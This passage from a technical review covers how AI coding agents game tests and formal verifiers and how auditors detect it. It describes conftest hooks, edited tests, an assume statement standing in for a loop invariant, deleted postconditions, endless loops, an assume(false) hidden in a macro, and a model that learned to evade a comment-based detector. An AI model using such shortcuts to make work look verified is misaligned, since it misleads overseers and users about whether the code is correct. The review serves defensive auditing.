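Shortcuts can also spread when agents reuse code. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing submissions from an agent that had learned to use conftest hooks, then set them different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed shortcuts in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The shortcuts probably spread in part because a conftest file looks like ordinary test setup code. An auditor who finds one such file has good reason to search the rest of the project for copies.

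### Judging a trajectory alone or among others

Deshpande and colleagues built TRACE, a set of labelled examples. The test in which ProgramBench's judges disagreed had no such labels. TRACE contains 517 trajectories, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 categories of shortcut, from edited tests to code that manipulates a time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories as conversations between a user and a coding agent, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

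The judges received either one trajectory or a group of five or ten. The scores mentioned earlier are the "detection rates" of GPT-5.2, the best judge, which were 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups.

Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe the 63% as the share of shortcuts detected, but they define the detection rate as a macro F1 score. An F1 score combines the share of items flagged as a class that really belong to it with the share of the class that the judge found. The macro version averages the F1 scores for shortcuts and honest trajectories.

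These examples show what the scores mean for a set of 268 shortcuts and 249 honest trajectories:

| Hypothetical judge | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 33% |
| Flags one shortcut in eight, with no false alarms | 45% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% |
| Flags just over a third of the shortcuts, with no false alarms | 63% |

GPT-5.2's actual recall could be higher than in these examples, because a judge that raises false alarms needs to find more shortcuts to reach the same score. Even so, 45% is a poor result on this mix.

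Comparison helps because a shortcut can be easier to recognise beside an honest solution. If nine programs calculate a result and the tenth returns a constant, the constant stands out. Judges did better when 90% of the group was honest than when 25% was. Comparison could help less in an audit if the agent tends to use the same shortcut every time, because all the trajectories would look alike. An auditor could add solutions by people or other models for contrast.

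Judges were fairly good at identifying changes to tests, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95 for naming the right category. They scored between 0 and 0.4 on shortcuts that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool.

The three best judges gave the same verdict in about 91% of cases, so combining them would add little.

### Reading the model's internal states

A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, which change from one layer of the model to the next. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers. HACKTRACE uses probes to look for signs of a shortcut while the model is still writing its code.

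Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 trajectories from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model could change both the solution and the tests in some trajectories, but only the solution in others. The researchers trained the detector on 375 programming problems and tested it on 315 different ones.

The most accurate version that does not need to rerun the language model adds three scores from probes and one from 22 static features of the finished files, such as whether the agent removed a test case or copied a visible answer into its code. Calculating the combined score takes about 8 milliseconds.

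Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.997 for this version. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a detector ranks shortcuts above honest programs. Suppose one problem has two trajectories with shortcuts and three honest ones, which makes six pairs of one shortcut and one honest trajectory. If the detector scores the shortcut higher in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

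The 0.997 is the average over the 239 test problems that had both kinds of trajectory. It measures how well the detector ranks trajectories, not the share of its verdicts that are right, which depends on the chosen cut-off. At a cut-off that flags 1% of honest trajectories, the detector flags 99% of the shortcuts. If 100 of 10,000 programs contain shortcuts, this cut-off produces 99 correct flags and 99 false alarms.

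Several features of the study made the shortcuts easier to detect:

- **The shortcuts left obvious traces.** The static features alone reached an AUC of 0.985. When the model could edit the tests, 98% of its shortcuts did so.
- **The labels came from a similar source.** GPT-5.4 labelled most of the trajectories, and it saw a comparison of the original and final tests that also supplied some of the static features. The detector may partly have learned to reproduce GPT-5.4's judgments. A human check of 305 trajectories agreed with 97% of the labels, but the reviewer had help from a language model.
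- **The instructions invited shortcuts.** They told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only, they also said that recognising the example inputs and printing the answers would count as success.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the invitations, testing six detectors but not the combined one. When the model could edit the tests, it still used shortcuts in 19.5% of trajectories, and the detectors found 76% to 96% of them. When the tests were read-only, removing the invitations reduced the rate from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 shortcuts in 4,000 trajectories. The detectors found 70% to 87% of those, but 37 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

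The probes will not work unchanged on another model, because each model has its own internal states. The number in a given position may be a useful sign in Qwen3-8B and mean nothing in a different model. Jiang and colleagues repeated part of their work with Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. The results supported their finding that detectors should learn from failed attempts at shortcuts as well as successful ones, but they do not show that a probe trained on one model works on the other.

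Larger models may also use subtler shortcuts. Qwen3-8B had at most three turns per problem and could write about 600 tokens (pieces of text) in each. An agent that works for a thousand steps could spread a shortcut over many files. An outside auditor usually can't see a commercial model's internal states and can examine only the files and the trajectory.

The detector's score can also be used as a penalty in training. Each program gets 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus the detector's score (from 0 to 1) multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 2 or 10, the share of passing programs that contained shortcuts fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. With a weight of 0.5, it stayed at 81%. At that weight, a program that passes by using a shortcut still gets 0.5 points when the detector gives it the maximum score, while a program without shortcuts that fails the tests gets none.

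Training against a detector can make it useless for a later audit. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model against a detector based on word frequencies, the model learned to write shortcuts with almost no comments. The detector's AUC on passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually ranked honest programs as more suspicious than shortcuts. A static detector that also examined the structure of the code remained effective over the same period. An auditor should ask which detectors the developer used in training and include at least one the developer did not use.

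### Planting faults to test the tests

Weak tests make many of these shortcuts possible, and an auditor can measure that weakness with mutation testing. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus (*MIST-RL*, 2026), and runs the tests on each changed program, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

Consider an alarm that should sound when a temperature is above a limit:

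```python
def alarm(temperature, limit):
    return temperature > limit
```

There are two tests. At 90 degrees with a limit of 80 the alarm should sound, and at 70 degrees it should not.

| Change | Result at 90 | Result at 70 | Do the tests notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | No alarm | Alarm | Yes |
| Always return `True` | Alarm | Alarm | Yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Alarm | No alarm | No |

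The mutation score is 2 out of 3. A single test would run every line of the function, so line coverage would be 100% and would not reveal the problem. A test at exactly 80 degrees would catch the third mutant.

A perfect mutation score does not rule out stored answers, because a program that contained only the three expected results would pass all three tests. An auditor therefore needs a strong test suite and inputs that the program's author has not seen.

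The method can also show where to look for shortcuts. TestJack, by Yao and colleagues, instructs the auditing agent to plant faults only in the files that the coding agent changed. If the tests still pass with a fault in place, they do not fully check that part of the code, so the auditing agent examines it more closely.

Changes to single symbols may be too easy for tests to catch. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a language model rewrites a correct fix in eight plausible but wrong ways. A test that checks only whether the original error is gone catches at most one of them. The method doesn't count a crash as a catch, because a test should detect the wrong result.

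Running every test on the correct program is also important, because a test that always fails would otherwise catch every mutant and get a perfect score. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which measures how well agents write tests for 165 programs, runs each suite three times on the reference implementation and removes any test that fails or whose results change between runs.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect fixes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug-fixing tasks. The fixes were meant to pass each project's existing tests. Rajan reported that wrong fixes passed on 14 of 49 tasks, or about 29%. Nine of these tasks had a wrong fix pass in the first round, and the other five did so only after the model had used the logs of its failed attempts. All 14 tasks came from two software projects, so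 the rate may not apply to the whole benchmark.

Rajan also compared how 134 AI systems performed on the 14 affected tasks and on the other 35. The systems scored about 14 percentage points higher on the affected tasks, after adjustment for difficulty as rated by human developers. Some of this gap could come from shortcuts, but weak tests also accept honest mistakes, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

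Rajan then tried to repair the weak test suites by having a language model write new tests. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix. One checked that a function decoded text when the function was meant to encode it. An LLM judge had approved several of the failing tests because it only read the code. Rajan changed the process so that every new test had to pass on the correct fix before the judge saw it, and the model could try again after a failure. The changed process repaired nine of the 11 test suites that its quality score had marked for repair.

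## Verified code whose proof assumes its conclusion

The tests of the `alarm` function missed an error that appeared only when the temperature was exactly at the limit. Formal verification can rule out such errors by proving that a program meets its requirements for every possible input. It needs a specification, which states in a formal language what the code must do, and a proof that the code does it. A program called a verifier checks the proof.

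Language models can take shortcuts in formal verification too. Verifiers have features that make them accept a statement without proof, and a model can use one to assume what it was supposed to prove. It can also weaken the specification so that there is less to prove.

### How a verifier covers every input

Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, explain the process with a short method in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A slightly rewritten version looks like this:

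```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (largest: int)
  ensures a <= largest && b <= largest
  ensures largest == a || largest == b
{
  if a < b { largest := b; } else { largest := a; }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method finishes. Here, `largest` must be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. A specification can also have preconditions, which begin with `requires` and must hold before the method runs.

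If P is the precondition, s the code and Q the postcondition, Dafny must establish this:

P ⇒ wp(s, Q)

Here wp(s, Q), the weakest precondition, is the least demanding condition under which s finishes with Q true. `Max` has no precondition, so Dafny must show that the weakest precondition always holds. This comes down to two statements:

- If a ≥ b, then a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and a equals a or b.
- If a < b, then b ≥ a, b ≥ b, and b equals a or b.

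Dafny passes both statements to Z3, an automatic solver, which looks for integers that would make either one false. If Z3 proves that none exist, Dafny accepts the method without running it.

Verus does the same for programs written in Rust. On harder programs, Dafny and Verus need hints, such as an intermediate fact for the solver to prove first. The compiler removes these hints, so they have no effect on the finished program. In Lean, which is also popular for mathematics, users instead build an explicit proof, and Lean checks each step.

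Formal verification is already in commercial use. Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorisation engine in Dafny and verified it, and that engine runs a billion times per second.

### Why verifiers have escape hatches

A proof about software has to start from some facts it cannot prove, such as how a processor or an outside library behaves. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that escape hatches exist to state these facts without proof. They are also useful while a proof is unfinished.

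| Construct | What the verifier accepts without proof | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` in Verus and Dafny | The stated fact, from that line on | Marking a step that still needs a proof |
| `admit` in Verus | Whatever the author still has to prove at that point | Leaving one part for later while working on another |
| `external_body` in Verus | A function's postconditions, whatever its code does | Describing hardware or an unverified library |
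| `axiom` in Verus, `{:axiom}` in Dafny | A fact, or the stated properties of a function | Stating a standard mathematical result |
| `sorry` in Lean | Any statement | Leaving a gap to fill later |

Bakšys and colleagues needed axioms because their tasks were competition mathematics problems, and Dafny has no built-in logarithm. They declared the logarithm through axioms stating its properties, such as that it is positive for numbers greater than 1. They also declared 160 standard results as axioms and later proved 128 of them. Proving them matters because one false axiom can make a false theorem provable.

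Some honest proofs are unfinished and still contain assumptions. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) had Claude verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to the one before it and the one after it. Over four phases, the number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11. Verus then reported 45 items verified and no errors. The remaining 11 assumptions all concerned the same unproved connection, between the chain of links and the abstract sequence it represents. The paper discloses them, but Verus's counts would look the same for a complete proof.

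### A proof that assumes the postcondition

In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write Verus proofs. The training data was mostly 6.9 million verified programs generated by other models. Models, especially smaller ones, tended to write proofs that passed Verus without showing that the code was correct. The researchers had to filter these out because a model trained on them would write such proofs more and more often.

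In one example, the model had to prove that a function returns `true` exactly when every number in the list `l` is less than `t`:

```rust
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{
    for i in 0..l.len()
    {
        if l[i] >= t {
            return false;
        }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
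    true
}
```

The expression after `result ==` means "for every position `i` in the list, the number there is less than `t`". If the function reaches `return false`, it has just found a number that is not less than `t`, so the expression is false and matches the result. If the function reaches the end, it returns `true`, so Verus needs a proof that every number is less than `t`. The `assume` line states this without proof, and Verus reports success.

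An honest proof would use a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every round of the loop:

```rust
for i in 0..l.len()
    invariant forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> l[j] < t,
```

Under this invariant, all the numbers checked so far are less than `t`. It holds before the first round because the function has not checked any numbers yet. In each round, the function returns `false` unless the next number is also less than `t`, so the invariant still holds if the loop continues. After the last round, the invariant covers the whole list, which proves what the `assume` line stated without proof.

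The code in this example is correct, so no test would reveal a problem. But the same assumption would make Verus accept incorrect code. If `>=` became `>`, the function would return `true` for a list containing only 5 and a threshold of 5. Verus would still report success, as it would if the model deleted the whole loop.

### Comparing the files before and after

Di and colleagues' checker compares the original file with the model's version and rejects the proof if the model has added any `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` or similar keyword. A complete ban would be simpler but would also reject tasks that came with legitimate assumptions.

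The keyword check cannot detect changes to the specification, the most common form of cheating the researchers saw. One model had to prove that a set was finite and had a certain size. It deleted the word `ensures`, which turned both postconditions into preconditions. The proof was then trivial because it assumed what the model was supposed to prove.

To detect such changes, the checker parses both files into syntax trees and hashes each function's specification. It hashes the text of the smallest parts, such as names and symbols, then combines these hashes with the type of expression that contains them. It repeats this until it has one hash for the whole specification. If a function is missing or its hash has changed, the checker rejects the file. Extra spaces don't change the hash, but replacing `<` with `<=` does.

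The published algorithm joins the hashes with a vertical bar, which could mean placing them end to end or combining their bits with OR. An auditor who reimplements the check should place them end to end, because OR ignores order and would give `a < b` and `b < a` the same hash.

In one shortcut, a model put an endless loop just before a function's final line, without adding an assumption or a new specification. A postcondition applies only when a function returns, and this one never did, so Verus accepted the function. A later version of Verus requires every loop to have a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks with each iteration, so that Verus can prove the loop ends.

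### A marker hidden in a macro

Strelbytska and colleagues had agents prove properties of distributed systems, such as databases that run on several machines. Their check requires more of the original file to stay unchanged, including the executable code and the definitions used in the specification. Suppose a postcondition requires a function to return `seq_max` of a list, where `seq_max` is defined elsewhere in the file. A model could leave the postcondition alone and redefine `seq_max` as zero. Comparing the definitions with the originals would reveal this, and comparing the executable code would reveal an added endless loop.

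A separate check rejects any trust marker (their term for an escape hatch) that appears in the model's file but not in the original task. One of their examples hides the marker in a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler inserts wherever the name appears:

```rust
macro_rules! m { () => { assume(false) } }
proof { m!(); }
```

Assuming `false` lets you prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A search of the proof itself would find only the macro call `m!()`. But the checker rejects the file because the macro's definition contains `assume`, which was not in the task. The same rule catches a line that imports `admit` under the name `shh`.

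A rule based on the file's text could still miss a macro from another package, so an auditor should also check that the model has not added any packages.

The agents could not approve their own work either. The checks ran under a separate user account, and only that account could accept a proof. It also kept a signed record of every decision.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) let models fill only marked gaps in a file, so the models could not edit the specification between them. Vericoding is their term for generating verified code from a formal specification. The researchers anticipated that a model might comment out the specification by opening a comment in one gap and closing it in the next, but none of the models tried this.

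### Changes that do no harm

A checker can safely allow changes that make a specification stronger. Bakšys and colleagues' validator requires the preconditions to match the original exactly, but it accepts extra postconditions as long as all the original ones remain.

The `Max` method shows why preconditions and postconditions need different rules. If a model adds the precondition `a >= b`, it can always return `a` and the proof will pass, although the method is wrong whenever `b` is larger. An extra postcondition only gives the model more to prove, since the original postconditions must still hold.

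Removing a precondition would also be logically safe, since the proof would then cover more inputs. The validator rejects this anyway, perhaps because an exact match is simpler to check. Di and colleagues' hashes and Strelbytska and colleagues' comparison are stricter and also reject an added postcondition. This does little harm if the task is only to prove the given specification, but it would hinder a developer who wants to improve that specification.

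The validator also rejects new axioms and assumptions, except for axioms in the two library files that come with the benchmark, so an auditor has to review those files separately.

### Specifications that ask for too little

Keeping the original specification unchanged does not help if it was too weak. Without its second postcondition, `Max` could return |a| + |b|, which is never smaller than either input but usually isn't the maximum.

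Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful outputs for each combination of language and task source, at most about 125 in total. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Roughly a quarter of these successes therefore proved something other than what the task's creators had intended. An LLM judge had already compared the translations with their originals, so it evidently missed some problems.

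In some of these cases, the model wrote a trivial program that met a weak specification. The model did not take a shortcut, because the specification was its only description of the task. The fault lies with whoever wrote or translated the specification, as it did with the faulty tests in *EvilGenie*.

A specification can also reveal the solution. If it defines the correct answer as a function, a model could delegate the work by submitting a program that simply calls that function. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevented this in Dafny and Verus with ghost functions, which exist only for the verifier, so the finished program cannot call them. A model can still copy the method that a ghost function describes.

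### True statements that say nothing

One of Strelbytska and colleagues' agents had to prove that a protocol for electing a leader from a group of computers never produces two leaders in the same term. The agent first claimed that this was false, but a second model found that its counterexample began with an impossible step. The agent then proved the property by showing that, in any group of two or more computers, none can ever become a candidate, so no leader is ever elected.

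The proof was valid, and the agent had not changed the specification. The error was in the protocol's description, which required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once. The same file included the claim that a leader eventually emerges, which was false for groups of three or more. An auditor who asked for a proof of both properties would have found the problem.

One way to look for empty statements is to run the verifier with no proof. Strelbytska and colleagues discarded translated tasks that passed this test. But a statement can pass without being empty. Dafny verified 95 of Bakšys and colleagues' 244 test problems with an empty proof, and these were real mathematical problems that Z3 could solve on its own.

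Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use a more specific test for mathematics in Lean. They replace the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof does not depend on that statement, most likely because the proof's assumptions contradict each other. They developed the test after finding such a contradiction in a formula that language models had checked and approved.

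They combined this test with numerical checks and LLM judges, then applied the combination to 471 labelled statements, some of which contained deliberate errors. It caught 98% of the incorrect statements, with a false-alarm rate of 45%. GPT-5.5 alone caught 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 18%. The combination is therefore useful where accepting a wrong statement would be harmful and experts have time to review many correct statements flagged by mistake.

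### What a verification rate leaves out

Studies of AI-written verified code often report only the share of programs that the verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide this into three "surfaces" on which a program can fail:

- **Surface A:** The verifier accepts the program.
- **Surface B:** At least one postcondition refers to the separate file that contains the specification.
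- **Surface C:** The specification expresses what the user wanted.

The check written for Surface B looks for a postcondition that names a function or predicate (a true-or-false condition) from the specification file. It was applied to an existing method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
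|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that passed the Surface B check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that they would finish and would not, for example, read past the end of a list, but not that they returned the right answer. The model was not necessarily cheating, because the example in its prompt had no postcondition either. That example contained test-like statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

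The last row needs more caution. A program that doubles a number could have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is a complete specification but fails the check because it refers to nothing from the other file. A postcondition that uses an always-true predicate from that file would pass. An auditor can use the check to find suspicious programs, but not to measure how many proofs are empty.

To study Surface C, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects any component that fails the Surface B check. They ran the resulting Rust programs on hidden tests. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. These failures could come from weak specifications or from faults in the tests, the test harness or the translation from Dafny.

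They also tested the specifications directly. One check turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, this postcondition accepts the wrong answer 0, so it fails the check.

Of the 1,316 programs on the second benchmark that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the full set of checks on preconditions, postconditions, code and proof. Since the code and proofs had already passed, most of the failures were probably in the preconditions or postconditions. A program can be verified and pass its tests even though its proof covers too little of what it should do.

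### What remains trusted after a clean check

Suppose the verifier accepts a program, the specification is unchanged and the model has added no assumptions. An auditor still has to trust five things:

- **The specification.** It has to describe what people need. If it describes a model of a system, as in *TLA-Verus*, someone must also show that the real software matches the model. Strelbytska and colleagues leave that step to future work.
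- **The verifier.** An error in it could make it accept a false proof. In Dafny and Verus this includes Z3, because these tools do not produce an explicit proof that another program could check. The rule about endless loops also shows that the meaning of "verified" can change between versions, so an auditor should record which version checked the proof.
- **The compiler.** It has to preserve the meaning of the verified code. In Vempaty and colleagues' tests, 209 of the 9,731 LiveCodeBench programs that Dafny accepted could not be compiled to Python. Those failures were obvious, but a compiler could also produce a program that runs and gives wrong answers.
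- **The declared assumptions.** Each one needs its own justification, whether it is an axiom about logarithms or one of the 11 `assume` statements in the linked list.
- **The unverified code that the program calls.** The verifier takes this code's stated behaviour on trust and does not examine what it does.

Unverified code can also hide delegation. Suppose a task forbids the built-in sort but lets programs declare outside functions with `external_body`. A program could declare the built-in sort this way, state that its output is sorted, and pass every list to it. The verifier would accept this because the proof covers what the program returns, not which function sorts the list. To rule out delegation, an auditor would have to list the external functions the program can reach, as in the reachability analysis of GPU kernels, and check them against the task's rules.

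## What safety standards require of AI-written code

Approval of safety-critical software depends on written evidence of how people specified, built and checked it. For civil aircraft, the usual guide to this evidence is DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the aviation body RTCA. In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one way of meeting the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer may use another method if it gives an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it.

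DO-178C has no separate category for AI-written code, so code from a language model has to meet the same objectives as code from an engineer.

IEC 61508 covers industrial systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and DO-178C covers aircraft software. All three standards require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, for example, has five levels, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety.

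### From requirements to code and back

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how DO-178C links requirements to code. At Level A, the links run from system requirements through high-level and then low-level software requirements to source code. An auditor must be able to trace every requirement to code and to a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

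Code that isn't needed to meet any requirement is called extraneous code. It counts as a finding even if it works correctly, because nobody has specified what it should do or assessed its effect on the rest of the system.

Testers derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercise. If some code doesn't run during the tests, a test or requirement may be missing, the code may be extraneous, or it may belong to a feature that the developers deliberately switched off in this configuration.

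For `my_sort`, an analyst would have to explain why no test reached the fallback line, even if nobody suspected a shortcut.

The developer could add a requirement for the fallback and a test with a long sorted list. The line would then be traced and covered, and it would be a violation only if `sorted` were separately banned. The European agency's guidance recommends that designers decide this earlier, by identifying foreseeable errors such as stack overflow and writing the protection against them into the requirements. A reviewer could then assess the fallback before anyone wrote it.

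### Coverage with two conditions

The required test coverage depends on the software's level. Level C software needs tests that run every statement. Level B also requires tests that make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

Suppose an aircraft may deploy its thrust reversers only if it is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever:

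```c
if (on_ground && lever_pulled) {
    deploy_reversers();
}
```

A programmer who wrote "or" in place of "and" would create a dangerous fault. The table compares the two versions.

| Test | On the ground? | Lever pulled? | Correct version ("and") | Faulty version ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Deploys | Deploys |
| 2 | No | Yes | Does not deploy | Deploys |
| 3 | Yes | No | Does not deploy | Deploys |
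| 4 | No | No | Does not deploy | Does not deploy |

Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 4 cover both outcomes of the decision, and the faulty version passes both tests. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the lever. The faulty version fails tests 2 and 3.

MC/DC usually needs at least one more test than there are conditions, or at least 11 tests for a decision with ten conditions. Testing every combination would take 1,024.

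### Which activity should expose which shortcut

DO-178C addresses mistakes rather than shortcuts, but several of its activities should expose both. The table applies these activities to four shortcuts from the earlier cases. The failures in the last column are hypothetical.

| Shortcut | Activity that should expose it | How the activity could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden library call | Analysis of how components call and depend on one another | The design permits the whole library without listing functions |
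| Stored test answers | Review of the source code against its requirements | The reviewer takes the stored answers for calibration data |
| Edited test | Change control and review of the test against its requirement | The agent edited the test before anyone saved an approved version |
| Assumed proof | Review of the assumptions behind a formal proof | The reviewer accepts a plausible but false justification |

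**Hidden library calls.** The European agency points out that dependency analysis relies on good design documents, which specify each component's interfaces. Without those specifications, an analyst can find a call to `qsort` but has nothing to compare it with. The library code is also part of the aircraft's software, so it needs its own evidence.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes an automatic version of this check, tested on two control modules from Scania trucks. For each module, an engineer writes a contract that lists every outside function the module may call. The VerNFR tool then searches the module's syntax tree for calls to outside functions not on the list. It also rejects function pointers, because they could hide which function a call reaches.

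The contract for a module that monitors steering fluid permits calls to 12 outside functions. Writing a contract took about one day per module, and the whole specification and verification effort took about two weeks. The researchers could copy the permitted calls from existing code, so a contract for a new module might take longer. The check would report an unlisted call to `qsort`, but it would miss forbidden work done inside a listed function.

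Structural coverage does not reveal stored answers. The earlier program that looked up the largest number in a table of two stored answers has one return statement and no decisions, so a single test gives it full coverage, including MC/DC. The function also traces to a real requirement, "return the largest number". A reviewer must notice that the code does not meet this requirement for lists outside the table.

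DO-178C does not require tests the programmer has never seen. An independent tester could still expose the table by testing the code on a third list. Review is harder in real control software, which often contains legitimate tables of engine or sensor data.

**Edited tests.** Change control keeps approved versions of the tests and records the reason for each later change, so a weakened assertion should show up as a difference between versions. The reviewer must then decide whether the old test was wrong, as some were in *EvilGenie*. Zietsman stresses that a record is not sufficient evidence just because it exists. A signed report of a passing test is weak evidence if the test no longer checks the requirement.

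DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, requires the applicant to justify the assumptions behind each proof, such as those left in the linked list. The European agency says that applicants should not use such supplements on their own, so a proof does not remove the need to trace requirements or control changes.

### When one AI system writes the code and the tests

Suppose a requirement is "The alarm shall sound when the temperature reaches the limit," and a language model implements it as `return temperature > limit`, which sounds the alarm only when the temperature exceeds the limit. If the same model writes the tests, it may repeat the error in a test that requires silence at exactly the limit. The code will then pass every test with full coverage, and all the links between requirement, code and tests will be in place.

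The independence requirement in DO-178C is meant to prevent this. For some objectives, and more of them at Level A than Level B, someone other than the developer must do the verification. The rule relies on a second person being unlikely to make the same mistake. That is much less safe to assume of two sessions of the same model, even if one is told to write the code and the other to test it.

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) call this risk "correlated blind spots" in *Generation and Verification*. They built a coding assistant for the car-parts company AUMOVIO with separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. The agent can call the verification tool, but developers can also run it themselves on any code, which prevents the agent from deciding that its own work needs no check.

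Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks. When asked which tool they used most, they chose the verification tool four times and each of the others three times. They also used it on code written by people. The sample is too small to establish a preference, and the study did not measure whether the arrangement caught more faults.

The close agreement among the best judges in Deshpande and colleagues' study suggests that a model from another company may share some of these blind spots. A stronger check is to have a person work out the expected results from the requirements before seeing the code. In the alarm example, that person would have to decide what should happen exactly at the limit.

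### When a tool needs qualification

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a software tool, which means giving evidence that a team can rely on it for a particular purpose. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the normal way.

A team can use an unqualified language model to write aircraft software if people carry out all the required verification on its code, because the team then relies on that verification rather than on the model. If the team skips the source-code review because the model's code is usually good, it is relying on the model and has to qualify it.

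DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria and sets one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs). TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Criterion | Effect of an error in the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It could put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | It could miss a fault, and the team also uses the result to reduce another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
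| 3 | It could miss a fault in the step it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A shortcut detector could need any of three treatments, depending on its use:

- If it adds warnings to a full human review, it needs no qualification. A reviewer can still find a shortcut that the detector misses.
- If it replaces the reviewer's search for banned functions, it meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5.
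- If the team also uses a clean result to justify dropping the analysis of dependencies, the detector meets criterion 2. For Level A or B software, it needs TQL-4.

To qualify a tool, the team has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so. This is feasible for a checker that must report every direct call to `qsort`, but much harder for an LLM judge that must find "any shortcut", because nobody can list all the cases in advance. A narrower claim, such as that the judge finds edited assertions in a specified test format, would be easier to support.

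Updates also complicate tool qualification. According to Zietsman's summary of DO-330, a team can reuse a qualified tool if the tool, its settings and its intended use have not changed. If only the environment changes, the team must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the team must requalify it, although analysing the change can limit how much work they repeat. A team using a commercial model would need a fixed version, because an unannounced update could invalidate the qualification evidence.

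Under ISO 26262, the team similarly considers whether a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely later checks are to reveal it. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how observable its output is. They warn against rejecting these tools without justification as well as relying on them too much.

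### Functions that MISRA C bans

DO-178C requires a project to set and follow a coding standard, but does not specify which one. A common choice for C is MISRA C, a set of guidelines that restrict the language to safer and more predictable constructs. Each guideline is mandatory, required or advisory. Programmers must always follow mandatory guidelines, but may depart from required ones if they document and justify the exception. Advisory guidelines are recommendations.

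A C version of `my_sort` would break two required rules in MISRA C:2012. Rule 17.2 forbids functions that call themselves, as `quicksort` does. Rule 21.9 forbids the library functions `qsort` and `bsearch`, partly because `qsort` may itself use nested calls, which makes its memory use hard to predict. Another required rule, 21.3, forbids the standard functions for allocating and releasing memory, such as `malloc` and `free`.

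These rules avoid one of the problems with benchmark bans because they list the forbidden functions, so a static analyser can search for them. MISRA has published newer editions, including one in 2025, so an audit report should state which edition the audit used.

The 2012 edition also has an appendix on automatically generated code. It was meant for tools that translate a diagram or mathematical model into C, where engineers may review the model and never read the C. The appendix puts rules that mainly help human readers in a separate "readability" category, since they matter less when nobody will read the code.

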